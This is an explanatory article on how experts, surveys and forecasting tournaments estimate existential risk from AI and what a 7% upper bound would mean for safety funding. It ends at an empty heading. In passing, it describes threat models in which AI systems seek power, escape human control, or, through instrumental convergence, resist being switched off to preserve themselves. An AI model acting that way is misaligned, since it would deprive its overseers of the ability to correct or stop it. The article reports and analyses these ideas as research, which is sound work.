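# Expert and public estimates of existential risk from advanced AI, and what a 7% upper bound means for funding

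## What an estimate of AI existential risk is an estimate of

Existential risk from advanced AI is the possibility that highly capable AI systems will cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. No such event has happened, so estimates of its probability depend on people's judgement. Researchers poll AI scientists and the general public, run forecasting tournaments, and break the path to catastrophe into steps and estimate the probability of each. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists individual estimates ranging from 0%, for the investor Marc Andreessen, to 99.9%, for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy.

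People in the field call this number p(doom), short for "probability of doom". Estimates of it vary partly because people disagree about what AI will do and partly because they are answering different questions, and readers can't tell from a percentage alone which question someone answered. Funders who weigh AI safety against other causes need to know, because two people can give different figures without disagreeing, or give the same figure while worrying about quite different things.

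### Extinction, disempowerment and existential catastrophe

Human extinction means that no living humans remain. Existential catastrophe is a wider term. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, follows the philosopher Toby Ord in using it to mean the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction would normally destroy that potential, but so would other events. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives the examples of a war or pandemic after which survivors live at subsistence level and technological civilisation never returns, and a totalitarian regime that uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the planet. As a working approach, she counts any event that is about as bad as premature human extinction, or worse. This definition depends on a value judgement, so two people can agree on what will happen and still disagree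 on whether it counts as an existential catastrophe.

AI adds the possibility of permanent disempowerment, which older discussions of catastrophe seldom dwelt on. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines this as humanity losing meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation, with no realistic way of getting it back. People might remain alive, numerous and even prosperous. Carlsmith thinks it 95% likely that such an outcome, if unintentional, would be an existential catastrophe. He leaves the remaining 5% mainly for the possibility that the AI systems in charge would build a good future anyway.

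Estimates for these outcomes are not interchangeable. If someone puts 2% on AI causing extinction, 6% on humans surviving but permanently losing control, and 0% on any other permanent catastrophe, their estimate of existential catastrophe is 8%. Reporting that as an 8% extinction risk would overstate their estimate of extinction fourfold. An argument for extinction also needs more steps. Human populations are scattered, and as Sienicki and Sienicki point out, an AI-driven process that wrecked the world's institutions would still need some further means of killing everyone who survived. Grey and Segerie use "catastrophic" for milder risks, which affect roughly a tenth of the world's population but leave recovery possible, and reserve "existential" for losses that nobody can reverse.

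Even careful writers confuse existential risk with extinction risk. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey that asked for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" within the next 100 years. Grey and Segerie report the mean answer, 14.4%, as an extinction risk, but the survey doesn't show how much of that figure respondents assigned to extinction.

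### By what date

A longer period gives a catastrophe more time to happen, so its probability can only rise or stay level. Carlsmith chose 2070 because many of his readers could expect to live to see whether his claims were right. He first put the risk by that date at about 5%, raised his estimate to more than 10% in May 2022, and noted that a later date would increase it. Ord's estimate of about 10% for AI that does not share human aims covers the period to 2120, according to the database of estimates that Aird (2020) compiled. The different dates alone could therefore explain the gap between Carlsmith's original 5% and Ord's 10%.

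Some analysts try to put such figures on a common scale by assuming that the risk is the same every year. Aird's database includes the philosopher John Leslie's estimate of a 30% chance of extinction from any cause over the next five centuries. Under constant risk, this becomes 1 − 0.7^(1/5), or about 7% per century. Constant risk is a reasonable assumption for asteroid impacts but a poor one for AI, because the risk from AI is probably concentrated around the years when very capable systems first appear. Someone who expects those systems in 2040 would spread the same total risk over time very differently from someone who expects them in 2300.

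*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a 2023 experiment in which eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics, most of them forecasters with unusually accurate records, discussed the subject for eight weeks. At the end, the median worried participant put the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, more than 150 times the median sceptic's 0.12%. When the question covered the next thousand years and a broader set of severe harms, including very low well-being and large falls in population, the medians were 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics. The horizon and the outcome changed together, so these figures can't show how much each contributed. The worried group did, however, place most of its probability before 2100, while the sceptics spread theirs more evenly over the millennium.

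### On what conditions

Many estimates are conditional: they give the risk on the assumption that someone builds very capable AI. Others are unconditional and include the chance that nobody does. Converting one into the other takes a multiplication. With invented numbers, if the chance of such AI by 2100 is 80%, and the chance of catastrophe given such AI is 10%, then

0.80 × 0.10 = 0.08,

or 8% unconditionally. (The sum leaves out any risk from weaker systems in the remaining 20% of cases, which a full calculation would add.) Division reverses the step. Carlsmith's 5% begins with a 65% chance that the relevant systems become feasible by 2070, so his estimate given feasibility is about 8%. Anyone who sets his 5% beside another person's conditional 8% and concludes that he is the more optimistic of the two has made a mistake.

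Conditioning a risk estimate on the arrival of advanced AI changes the estimate less when that arrival is more certain. Both groups in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues put the chance of AI that outperforms humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 at about 90%, so conditioning on its arrival would shift their figures by only about a tenth. The groups disagreed about other things, including how well society would respond to the danger.

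Forecasters often don't state what they expect people to do about the risk. Carlsmith expects smaller failures to come first and to prompt product recalls, regulation or international agreements, and he lowered his estimate accordingly. His 5% forecast includes the effect of these responses, and it would be higher if he expected people to ignore the warnings. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the risk is 15% if all safety work stops today and 10% if it continues as planned. The ordinary forecast is 10%. A funder can't tell from either number what an additional grant would achieve, because that depends on how far below 10% the grant could push the risk.

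### By which routes

Total AI existential risk covers every way advanced AI could cause an existential catastrophe: systems that escape human control, people who misuse systems that work as intended, and wars that AI makes more likely or deadlier. Loss-of-control risk is the part that comes from AI systems acting against human intentions in ways that people cannot correct. Carlsmith's estimate is narrower still, covering only systems that seek power over humans. It excludes misuse and losses of control that do not involve power-seeking.

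An estimate can vary widely depending on which routes to catastrophe it includes. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, a 2023 entry to an essay contest run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimates the chance of existential catastrophe at about 6% through loss of control and about 12% through all AI routes together. Both figures are conditional on artificial general intelligence (AGI) arriving by 2070, with AGI here meaning AI that can do any economically valuable cognitive task as well as a human professional.

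The calculation starts from the forecasting site Metaculus, where users gave a 38% chance that the world's population would fall by at least a tenth within some five-year period before 2100, and a 46% chance that AI would be the cause of such a catastrophe. Multiplying these gives 17%. The entrants divided this by a 65% chance of AGI by 2070 to get a 26% chance of an AI-related catastrophe given AGI. They then sorted possible futures by the intensity of competition, the speed of AI progress, the number of leading systems and whether those systems shared their operators' aims. For each kind of future, they judged how often loss of control would cause the catastrophe and how often humanity would fail to recover.

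| Given AGI by 2070 | Loss of control | Other AI routes | All AI routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity does not recover | 5.7% | 6.0% | 11.7% |
| Humanity recovers | 3.3% | 10.9% | 14.3% |
| Any AI-related catastrophe | 9.1% | 16.9% | 26.0% |

(Small differences in the sums are due to rounding.) Loss of control causes about a third of the catastrophes in this model but about half of the existential ones, because the entrants judged that humanity would not recover from 63% of loss-of-control catastrophes, compared with about 35% of the others. A reader could take 6%, 12% or 26% from the same table and call it the risk from AI.

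The numbers are fragile. Dividing 17% by 65% assumes that every AI catastrophe before 2100 follows AGI by 2070; if some happen without AGI by that date, the 26% is too high. The entrants used single values rather than ranges, and they counted existential catastrophes over a thousand years although their starting figures stop at 2100. One commenter doubted the share they gave to engineered pandemics, arguing that ordinary defences such as early detection and rapid vaccine production would also work against AI-designed pathogens. The boundary between the columns is also partly a matter of choice. The entrants put accidental escalation by automated military systems under loss of control, and deliberate weapons build-ups with AI's help under other routes. Drawing the line elsewhere would change the 6% but not the total.

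"Loss of control" can also refer to outcomes of differing severity. In *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), "strict" loss of control means permanent harm on the scale of extinction, and "bounded" loss of control covers less absolute cases. Published lists of p(doom) figures tend to leave out such distinctions. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" on the scale of civilisation at 10% to 25%, and said that he was adding together failures of the model and failures of people, organisations and states. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) nevertheless includes his remark among estimates of human extinction through loss of control. The same list gives 50% for the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, while Grey and Segerie give 10–20%.

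### Probability without a track record

Insurers estimate the risk of a house fire by counting past fires, and the historical record offers some similar help with natural threats to humanity. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) argues that nature has changed little in 10,000 years, so a hundred centuries without a natural human extinction make one unlikely in the next century. This argument does not apply to AI, because machines more capable than humans did not exist during those centuries.

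Some critics conclude that nobody should put a number on the risk. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of arguments about AI risk, attributes to two speakers the view that a probability is valid only if the event has happened before and its mechanisms are known, and that any probability of AI doom is therefore invalid. Taken strictly, this rule would forbid a probability for anything that could happen only once, however strong the other evidence. It also doesn't help people who must decide what to do anyway. Carlsmith observes that actions often express bets about the future even when nobody states a forecast. A government that spends nothing on a risk is in effect betting that the risk is small.

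A person's estimate of existential risk from AI is a subjective probability, a statement of how confident they are that the catastrophe will happen. Someone who gives 10% thinks it is about as likely as drawing the single red ball from a bag of ten. Such estimates can be tested across many forecasts, because about one in ten of the events a good forecaster rates at 10% should happen. A single forecast of existential catastrophe can't be tested this way, and if humanity went extinct, nobody would be left to check it. The forecast still has to be consistent with the person's other beliefs. For example, someone who counts extinction as a form of existential catastrophe can't coherently put 5% on extinction from AI and 3% on existential catastrophe from AI.

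The critics have a stronger case when they object to the precision of these estimates. When Carlsmith used low and high values in his own argument, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. Aird's database includes a figure of about 10% from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who said he had made it up and would give different numbers if asked again. Figures like these can show whether a person thinks the risk is negligible or substantial, but they are too imprecise to distinguish 5% from 7%.

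### Mean, median and 95th percentile

The figure reported for a group can vary severalfold depending on how its answers are summarized. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by the number of people. The median is the middle answer when they are ranked from low to high. The 95th percentile is the value that 95% of the answers are at or below.

If sixty of 100 people estimate the risk at 1%, thirty-six at 5% and four at 50%, the median is 1%. The four highest answers raise the mean to 4.4%. The 95th percentile is 5%, a tenth of the highest answer. Real groups show the same pattern. In July 2019, the median Metaculus forecast of the chance that no humans would be alive in 2100, from any cause, was 1%, while the mean was 8%. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, one in ten put at least 25% on an extremely bad outcome such as extinction, so the 90th percentile was about 25%.

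"Upper bound" usually means a 95th percentile of this sort, so a twentieth of the distribution may lie above it, in some cases far above. A strict maximum is a much stronger claim because it rules out every higher value. The difference matters for the 7% figure because the amount of risk limits how much good safety spending can do. If the risk is at most 7%, even a programme that eliminated it would lower the chance of catastrophe by no more than seven percentage points. For any given view of what is at stake and what the money can achieve, this ceiling limits the strength of the case for funding AI safety.

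## What surveys of AI researchers ask and find

In a 2023 survey by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Their median was 5% and their mean was 16.2%. Another 661 researchers in the survey answered a slightly different question, and their median was 10%. AI Impacts has polled AI researchers since 2016, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* describes the 2022 and 2023 rounds. A fourth round followed in December 2024, so the answers reported here are not the newest.

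### How AI Impacts recruits and questions researchers

For the 2023 round, AI Impacts collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in the previous year at one of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. It found email addresses for 20,066 of them, of which 18,459 worked, and 2,778 people responded, a rate of 15%. The 2022 round covered only two of the conferences and got 738 responses, a rate of 17%. In 2023, researchers from those two conferences gave much the same answers as the full sample, so adding the other venues probably doesn't explain differences between the years.

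AI Impacts described the subject vaguely in its invitation, so that people with strong views about AI risk would have no special reason to take part. Before the main mailing, the team offered one test group $50 each and another nothing. The group offered money responded at a substantially higher rate, and the team then made the same offer to everyone.

Respondents typed their probabilities of extinction as numbers instead of choosing from a list of ranges. Each received a random subset of the questions. Nearly all of them judged the long-run effects of very capable AI in general, and each then answered one of three questions about extinction. Random assignment means the three groups differ only by chance, so a large difference between their answers must come from the wording.

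Only about a quarter of respondents saw the question about extinction within 100 years. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the others received closely related versions, and that at least 95% of respondents answered some version of each of the two types of question that mentioned extinction. This design has confused some readers, because the small share who saw the 100-year question could suggest that most respondents avoided the subject.

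### Four questions about nearly the same catastrophe

For the general question, respondents were told to assume that machines will at some point be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which the survey calls "high-level machine intelligence". They then divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". For the extinction questions, respondents gave a single probability and were not told to assume anything about what AI would be able to do.

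| What AI Impacts asked about in 2023 | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An extremely bad outcome, given high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Extinction or similar disempowerment from future AI advances, with no date | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Extinction or similar disempowerment from future AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
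| Extinction or similar disempowerment because humans can't control advanced AI, with no date | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |

Loss of control is only one route to an AI catastrophe, so its probability can't exceed the total for all routes. Yet the researchers who considered only loss of control gave a higher median and mean than those who considered every route. The means differ by 3.2 points, about 2.7 times the standard error (the typical gap that chance alone would produce between random groups this large), so chance is an unlikely explanation. The 2022 round had the same pattern, with means of 20.5% for loss of control and 15.7% for all routes, although fewer than 170 people answered each question.

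The respondents' probabilities can't all be right, although no individual contradicted themselves, because nobody saw both questions. Perhaps mentioning a specific mechanism made the catastrophe easier to imagine. Some respondents may also have taken the loss of control for granted and estimated only the chance of catastrophe if it happened. The survey can't separate these explanations. Subtracting one figure from the other can't give the risk from misuse or war, because the result would be negative.

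Adding a 100-year limit lowered the mean from 16.2% to 14.4% and left the median at 5%. The change could be small because most researchers expect any catastrophe to come within a century, or because they paid little attention to the limit.

The format of the question seems to have mattered more. "Extremely bad" is at least as broad as extinction or permanent disempowerment, and the general question excluded the possibility that very capable AI never arrives. Both should have raised the answers, but the mean was only 9%, a little over half the mean for the undated extinction question. This is likely because respondents had to make five numbers add up to 100, so every point they gave to catastrophe had to come from a better outcome. Someone who gives a single number doesn't have to make that comparison.

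The choice of question also affects whether researchers appear to have become less worried. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents who gave it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%, while the mean answer to the undated extinction question rose slightly, from 15.7% to 16.2%. The median for an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. A 2019 survey by another team, summarised in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, offered 524 researchers a similar set of outcomes and got a median of 2%.

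Wording had even larger effects on forecasts of when AI would overtake people. Respondents collectively gave a 50% chance that machines could do every human task by 2047, but at the same probability, the date for every human occupation was 2116. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The 50% point for high-level machine intelligence was also 17 years away when AI Impacts supplied probabilities and asked for years, but 34 years away when it supplied years and asked for probabilities. Researchers whose forecasts change this much with the phrasing probably don't have settled probabilities for a survey to record.

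### Why the mean is three times the median

A median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% can come from the same answers only if some of them are very high. Half the respondents gave 5% or less. Even if all of that half had given exactly 5%, the other half would need to average

2 × 16.2 − 5 = 27.4%

to produce the overall mean. In practice many people in the lower half gave less than 5%, so the average for the upper half was higher still.

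The spread of the answers supports this. The middle half spanned 19 percentage points. The bottom of that range must be between 0% and the median of 5%, so the top must be between 19% and 24%. At least a quarter of respondents therefore answered 19% or higher. For the loss-of-control question, the middle half spanned 29 points and the median was 10%, which puts the top of the range between 29% and 39%.

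This shape also explains why the median doubled from one question to the other. People tend to choose round numbers, and few answers seem to have fallen between 5% and 10%. The median was therefore 5% when 47% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 10% when 51% did. A shift of four percentage points in the share of respondents doubled the median, although the distribution as a whole changed much less.

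A 7% upper bound doesn't fit this distribution. For the 100-year question, 41% of the researchers gave 10% or more, so 7% is at most about the 59th percentile of their answers, well below the 95th. Anyone who uses 7% as an upper bound must have a reason to discount the survey, or have a narrower outcome or a nearer date in mind.

There are reasons to discount the survey. AI researchers know the technology, but their training doesn't make them good forecasters, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* notes that experts often predict poorly even in their own fields. Respondents also disagree so widely that many of their estimates must be far from the truth. But poor forecasters can err in either direction, so this doesn't show that the true risk is lower than they think. A reader who rejects the survey still needs another basis for a figure of 7%.

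### The researchers who didn't reply

About 85% of the people AI Impacts contacted did not take part. This is normal for a survey with such a long mailing list, but the results could be biased if people who worry about AI were more willing to answer. At the extreme, if none of the nonrespondents would have given 10% or more, the share giving that answer would fall from 47% of respondents to about one in fourteen of everyone invited.

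The data show no sign of a bias that large. AI Impacts compared the response rates of different groups of researchers and found that most were similar. This check covers only characteristics that the team could look up for everyone on its list, which don't include opinions about extinction. But only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought extensively about the social impacts of smarter-than-human AI. Even if all of them gave 10% or more on the undated extinction question, removing them would reduce the share at that level only from 47% to about 41%. An excess of worried researchers who had already thought extensively about the subject therefore can't explain the result, though the remaining respondents could still be somewhat more worried than the researchers who didn't answer.

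A survey with stronger self-selection can give a very different answer. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how attendees at a Harvard University event answered an adapted version of the undated question before the event began. Their mean answer was 50.5%, and the median was in the 40% to 60% range. They chose from ranges instead of typing a number, the wording was slightly different, and more than two years of AI progress separated the surveys, so the difference in respondents doesn't explain the whole gap. The gap is still a good reason to check who was surveyed before comparing figures from different groups.

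### Asking about worries instead of probabilities

Researchers at University College London (UCL) objected to asking for a probability at all. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) put an open question to people who had posted AI papers on a large online repository: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team emailed 99,516 authors in the summer of 2024 and offered no payment. The response rate was 7.6%, about half that of AI Impacts. The team analysed 4,260 completed surveys, of which 3,718 answered the open question, and sorted the answers by hand into 51 categories, assigning up to three to each answer.

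The researchers' concerns were spread widely. Malicious use ranked first at 10.6%, followed by misuse at 9.9%, misinformation at 8.8% and job losses at 7.1%. Existential risk ranked sixteenth, at 3.4%. Most of the researchers (87%) thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

The 3.4% depends on how the coders defined their categories. They had a separate category for alignment and control, which covered worries about whether AI systems will pursue human aims and remain under human direction, and 4.0% of the answers fell into it. An answer could belong to both categories, so between 4.0% and 7.4% of respondents named at least one of them. Karanam, the project's main coder, writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story", partly because of this larger group. The categories also record the type of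 danger, not its severity, so someone who feared that terrorists would use AI to design a deadly virus could have been counted under malicious use.

O'Donovan and colleagues argue that the AI Impacts survey treated AI researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future. They also argue that asking for a probability hides the diversity and uncertainty of researchers' views and leaves no room for other ways of describing a risk. They note that the organisation behind the survey focuses on existential risk. Its funders, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, also pay for work on AI safety.

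AI Impacts has defended its method against critics, and the survey's design and results address some of their objections. The team presents researchers' guesses as one piece of evidence among several and does not claim that researchers can predict the future. It also asked about much more than extinction. In 2023, 1,345 respondents rated how much concern eleven dangers deserved, and they could add others. The results also show a diversity of views, with 64% of respondents giving some probability to both an extremely good and an extremely bad outcome. The complaint about hidden uncertainty applies better to people who quote only the median. The organisation's interests are a good reason to examine its methods, and outsiders can do so because the team registered its analysis plan in advance and published its anonymised data.

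Part of the criticism is right, because most people will give a number if a survey asks for one, whether or not they had one before. More than 90% of the people who saw each question answered it, although only about a tenth had thought extensively about the social impacts of smarter-than-human AI. Together with the large effects of wording, this suggests that many respondents made up their estimates on the spot, though a guess by someone who knows the field still carries some information.

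The two surveys don't conflict, because their questions differ. A researcher can put a 10% chance on extinction and still worry most about misinformation, which is already here, or think extinction very unlikely and still fear it most. When respondents to the AI Impacts survey rated the eleven dangers, for example, 86% said that false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. The rest of the top five were manipulation of public opinion, dangerous groups with powerful tools, authoritarian control and economic inequality. A catastrophe from an AI system with badly set goals was not among them, yet the median estimate of extinction or disempowerment was at least 5% under every wording of the question.

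The UCL survey shows that few researchers name an existential threat from AI as their greatest worry, but it can't show what probability the others would give it. Karanam's subtitle therefore goes too far in saying the survey suggests researchers are not concerned about such a threat. The AI Impacts results also don't show that the typical researcher is preoccupied with extinction.

The two results still seem inconsistent. A 5% chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of 400 million lives. If researchers ranked their worries by probability multiplied by harm, extinction would come far above most items on the UCL list. Perhaps they, like most people, give more weight to harms that are near, certain or easier to prevent. Or they may give the 5% figure when asked and otherwise ignore it. To find out, a survey would have to ask the same people both questions and have them explain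 any mismatch.

For funders, the researchers' views on priorities may be as useful as their probability estimates. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 70% thought that society should give AI safety research more priority. The survey defined this research broadly, including work on making AI systems easier to understand as well as research on existential risks, and half the respondents also saw work on bias among the examples. More than half rated the danger that advanced AI will do what people literally ask for, rather than what they want, as at least a very important problem. But they didn't generally think working on it today was more valuable than working on other AI problems. Someone can therefore consider the danger high without believing that additional funding should go toward reducing it.

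### What divides the experts

In the UCL data, 5% of researchers who thought artificial general intelligence inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main concern, compared with 1% of those who did not. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for the beliefs behind such differences. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 (about 10%) responded. They rated their agreement with nine statements about advanced AI and said how well they knew various technical terms.

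Their answers fell into two clusters. One camp saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off a system that behaves badly, and that talk of catastrophe is overblown. The other camp saw advanced AI as an agent that might escape control and expected it to develop a drive to preserve itself. The camps overlap considerably. Across the whole sample, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least 20% must have agreed with both.

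Much of the argument for worrying about AI agents rests on instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones. A system trying to cure a disease and a system trying to win at chess would both do better if they had more computing power and nobody switched them off. If the idea is right, an AI system could resist human control even if nobody built it to be hostile. Field writes in his abstract that only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, but his detailed results are less stark. In those, 21% said they knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name.

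Field found that people who knew the idea better were less likely to think the risks overstated, and he suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. Similarly, AI Impacts found that respondents who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes. But worry may also lead people to read about the subject, and those who find the basic premise implausible may stop reading before they learn the vocabulary. The correlation in Field's data was weak (−0.23), so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in whether people thought the risks overstated. His sample included safety researchers, whom he recruited mainly through the fellowship that supported his project. They knew the terms and were far more worried than the rest, so they may have produced part of the correlation.

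Field also ran a small experiment relevant to his explanation. He randomly gave each participant one of four short readings. Three were warnings about dangerous technology, by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the warnings had no clearly greater effect than the news article. A few minutes of reading is a weak test, and only 87 people reached the last part of the survey. Still, if ignorance of the arguments were the main cause of scepticism, the warnings would probably have had some visible effect. The disagreement may come from different views of what AI systems are or will become.

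### A Delphi study of nearer and smaller catastrophes

Surveys usually collect each person's answer once and in isolation. In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions over several rounds. After each round, the organisers show them the group's anonymised answers and reasons, and the experts can then revise their own answers. Anonymity is meant to keep senior people from dominating, and sharing reasons can clear up disagreements that come only from misreading the question.

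*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used this method with 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. The panel considered 24 risks, from fraud and loss of privacy to AI systems that pursue unintended goals. For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely each level was over the next five years. The panel put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10% or more for 18 of the 24, assuming organisations and governments carried on as they were. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception, cyberattack and weapons design.

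These numbers are much higher than the 5% from AI Impacts and cover a far shorter period, but they also include much less severe outcomes. "Catastrophic" here could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy or privacy. A million deaths would be about one person in 8,000 worldwide, and a cyberattack that killed nobody would qualify if it cost more than $100 billion. Humanity could recover from almost every catastrophe at this threshold, so the figures provide little evidence about existential risk. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with a threshold of 800 million deaths have produced estimates of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030.

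Adding the 24 probabilities together would not give a valid total, because the risks overlap and a single disaster could count under several of them. The makeup of the panel may have raised the estimates. Some experts volunteered, and every expert rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so the people who judged each danger were often those who had chosen to study it. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such specialists may be more worried than other experts and that the specialists have no track record as forecasters.

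In this study, unlike in the AI Impacts surveys, the experts also gave a second set of estimates, which assumed that organisations and governments would make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. The estimated chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities fell by about ten percentage points to 12%, and the estimated chance from AI systems with unintended goals fell by eight points to 9%. Funders need estimates of this kind, but the organisers didn't define the efforts, so each expert may have imagined different policies, and nobody estimated what any of them would cost.

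## Forecasting tournaments and estimates built step by step

A researcher who answers a survey may spend only a minute on the chance of human extinction. Participants in a forecasting tournament work on such questions for months and can earn money for doing it well. A step-by-step model gives a separate probability for each thing that would have to go wrong, so readers can see which judgements affect the result most. Both methods produce estimates that are better considered than most survey answers, but these estimates still differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

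### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It recruited specialists in AI and other dangers, and superforecasters, who had made unusually accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts among the 169 participants. But 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions, so the two totals are probably swapped.

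Over four stages, participants refined their own forecasts while debating them in teams, and each team wrote a summary of the main arguments it had heard. FRI gave prizes for good written explanations because it wanted to see whether people with opposing views could persuade one another.

In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), FRI's research director says his team spent about six months defining its terms. Earlier writers had used "AI risk" for everything from annoyance to extinction. In the tournament, an AI catastrophe meant AI causing the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. AI extinction meant AI killing everyone or leaving fewer than 5,000 people alive. Neither definition covers a future in which billions of people live under the permanent control of machines, so the tournament's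 extinction figures describe a narrower outcome than the one AI Impacts asked researchers about.

### Paying for forecasts that nobody can check

Tournaments normally use a proper scoring rule, under which forecasters do best on average by reporting what they believe. One such rule charges a penalty of (p − x)², where p is the forecast and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. For someone who believes the probability is q, the expected penalty is

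q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q),

which is lowest when p equals q.

Such a rule gives little help with extinction by 2100, because the payment would arrive decades late and nobody could collect it if the event happened. The rule also gives forecasters little incentive to report their true beliefs when probabilities are small. Reporting 0.38% when you believe 3% adds about 0.0007 to the expected penalty, roughly a fifteenth of the 0.01 added by reporting 60% when you believe 50%. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, argue that ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to this subject because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good short-run signs of long-run danger are hard to find.

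For questions about years after 2030, FRI used reciprocal scoring instead. Participants gave their own forecasts and predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. Those who predicted the others' forecasts best scored highest. This rewards careful thought as long as the others are thinking carefully too, since good arguments should lead many of them to similar answers.

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) tested the method by randomly assigning forecasters to different incentives. Forecasters scored this way were as accurate as those scored on real outcomes, and both groups did better than a control group. But if most participants share a mistake, a person who spots it earns nothing extra. The score also depends on predicting other people's views, so it measures how well someone understands the debate and only indirectly tests their own forecast of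 extinction.

The participants with the best reciprocal scores were less worried about AI. Among the top fifth of superforecasters, the median probability of AI extinction by 2100 was 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. Among the top fifth of AI experts, it was 0.24%, compared with 3% for all AI experts. If people who are better at predicting others' views are also better at predicting the distant future, the lower figures deserve more weight. But the top fifth of AI experts was only five people. Hadshar also notes that superforecasters outscored experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small social group whose members had often discussed forecasts with one another. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts.

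### What the experts and superforecasters forecast

| Median forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The AI experts' median probability of extinction by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters', and their median for catastrophe was between five and six times as high. About 30 experts answered these questions, so recruiting a few different people could have changed their medians noticeably. Both groups' medians for extinction were below 7%, but that doesn't make 7% an upper bound on the experts' views. Half of the experts gave at least 3%, and the median doesn't show how much higher their estimates were.

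People often confuse these figures with the tournament's estimates for all causes of extinction combined. The Forecasting Research Institute reports those medians as 6% for experts and 1% for superforecasters in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Even Karger, speaking from memory in the interview, gives these same numbers as the figures for AI.

The same confusion may affect a finding about AGI. After the tournament, participants estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100 if AGI arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median was 1%, whereas the same people had earlier put extinction caused by AI at 0.225%. Hadshar concludes that assuming AGI more than quadrupled their estimate. However, the later question didn't say that AI had to cause the extinction, and the superforecasters' median for all causes was already 1%. The AI experts went from 2% to 6%, which also matches the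 all-cause figure for experts. Participants may well have had AI in mind when they answered, but some or all of the increase could have come from the broader question.

The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100 (4% against 2.13%), but that AI was about five times as likely to cause extinction (0.38% against 0.074%). A funder who cares mostly about preventing large numbers of deaths could therefore rank the two risks differently from one who cares mostly about humanity's survival.

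FRI also asked participants how they would spend money on reducing existential risks. Both groups gave AI the largest share of an extra $10,000. When FRI asked them to divide $50 billion in a world with no existing spending, the superforecasters' final answers put nuclear risk first and AI second. Hadshar suggests the superforecasters considered AI underfunded at the margin, even though they thought it deserved less than nuclear risk overall. If so, people who put the chance of AI extinction below 1% still saw a case for more spending on AI risk.

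### Why few people changed their minds

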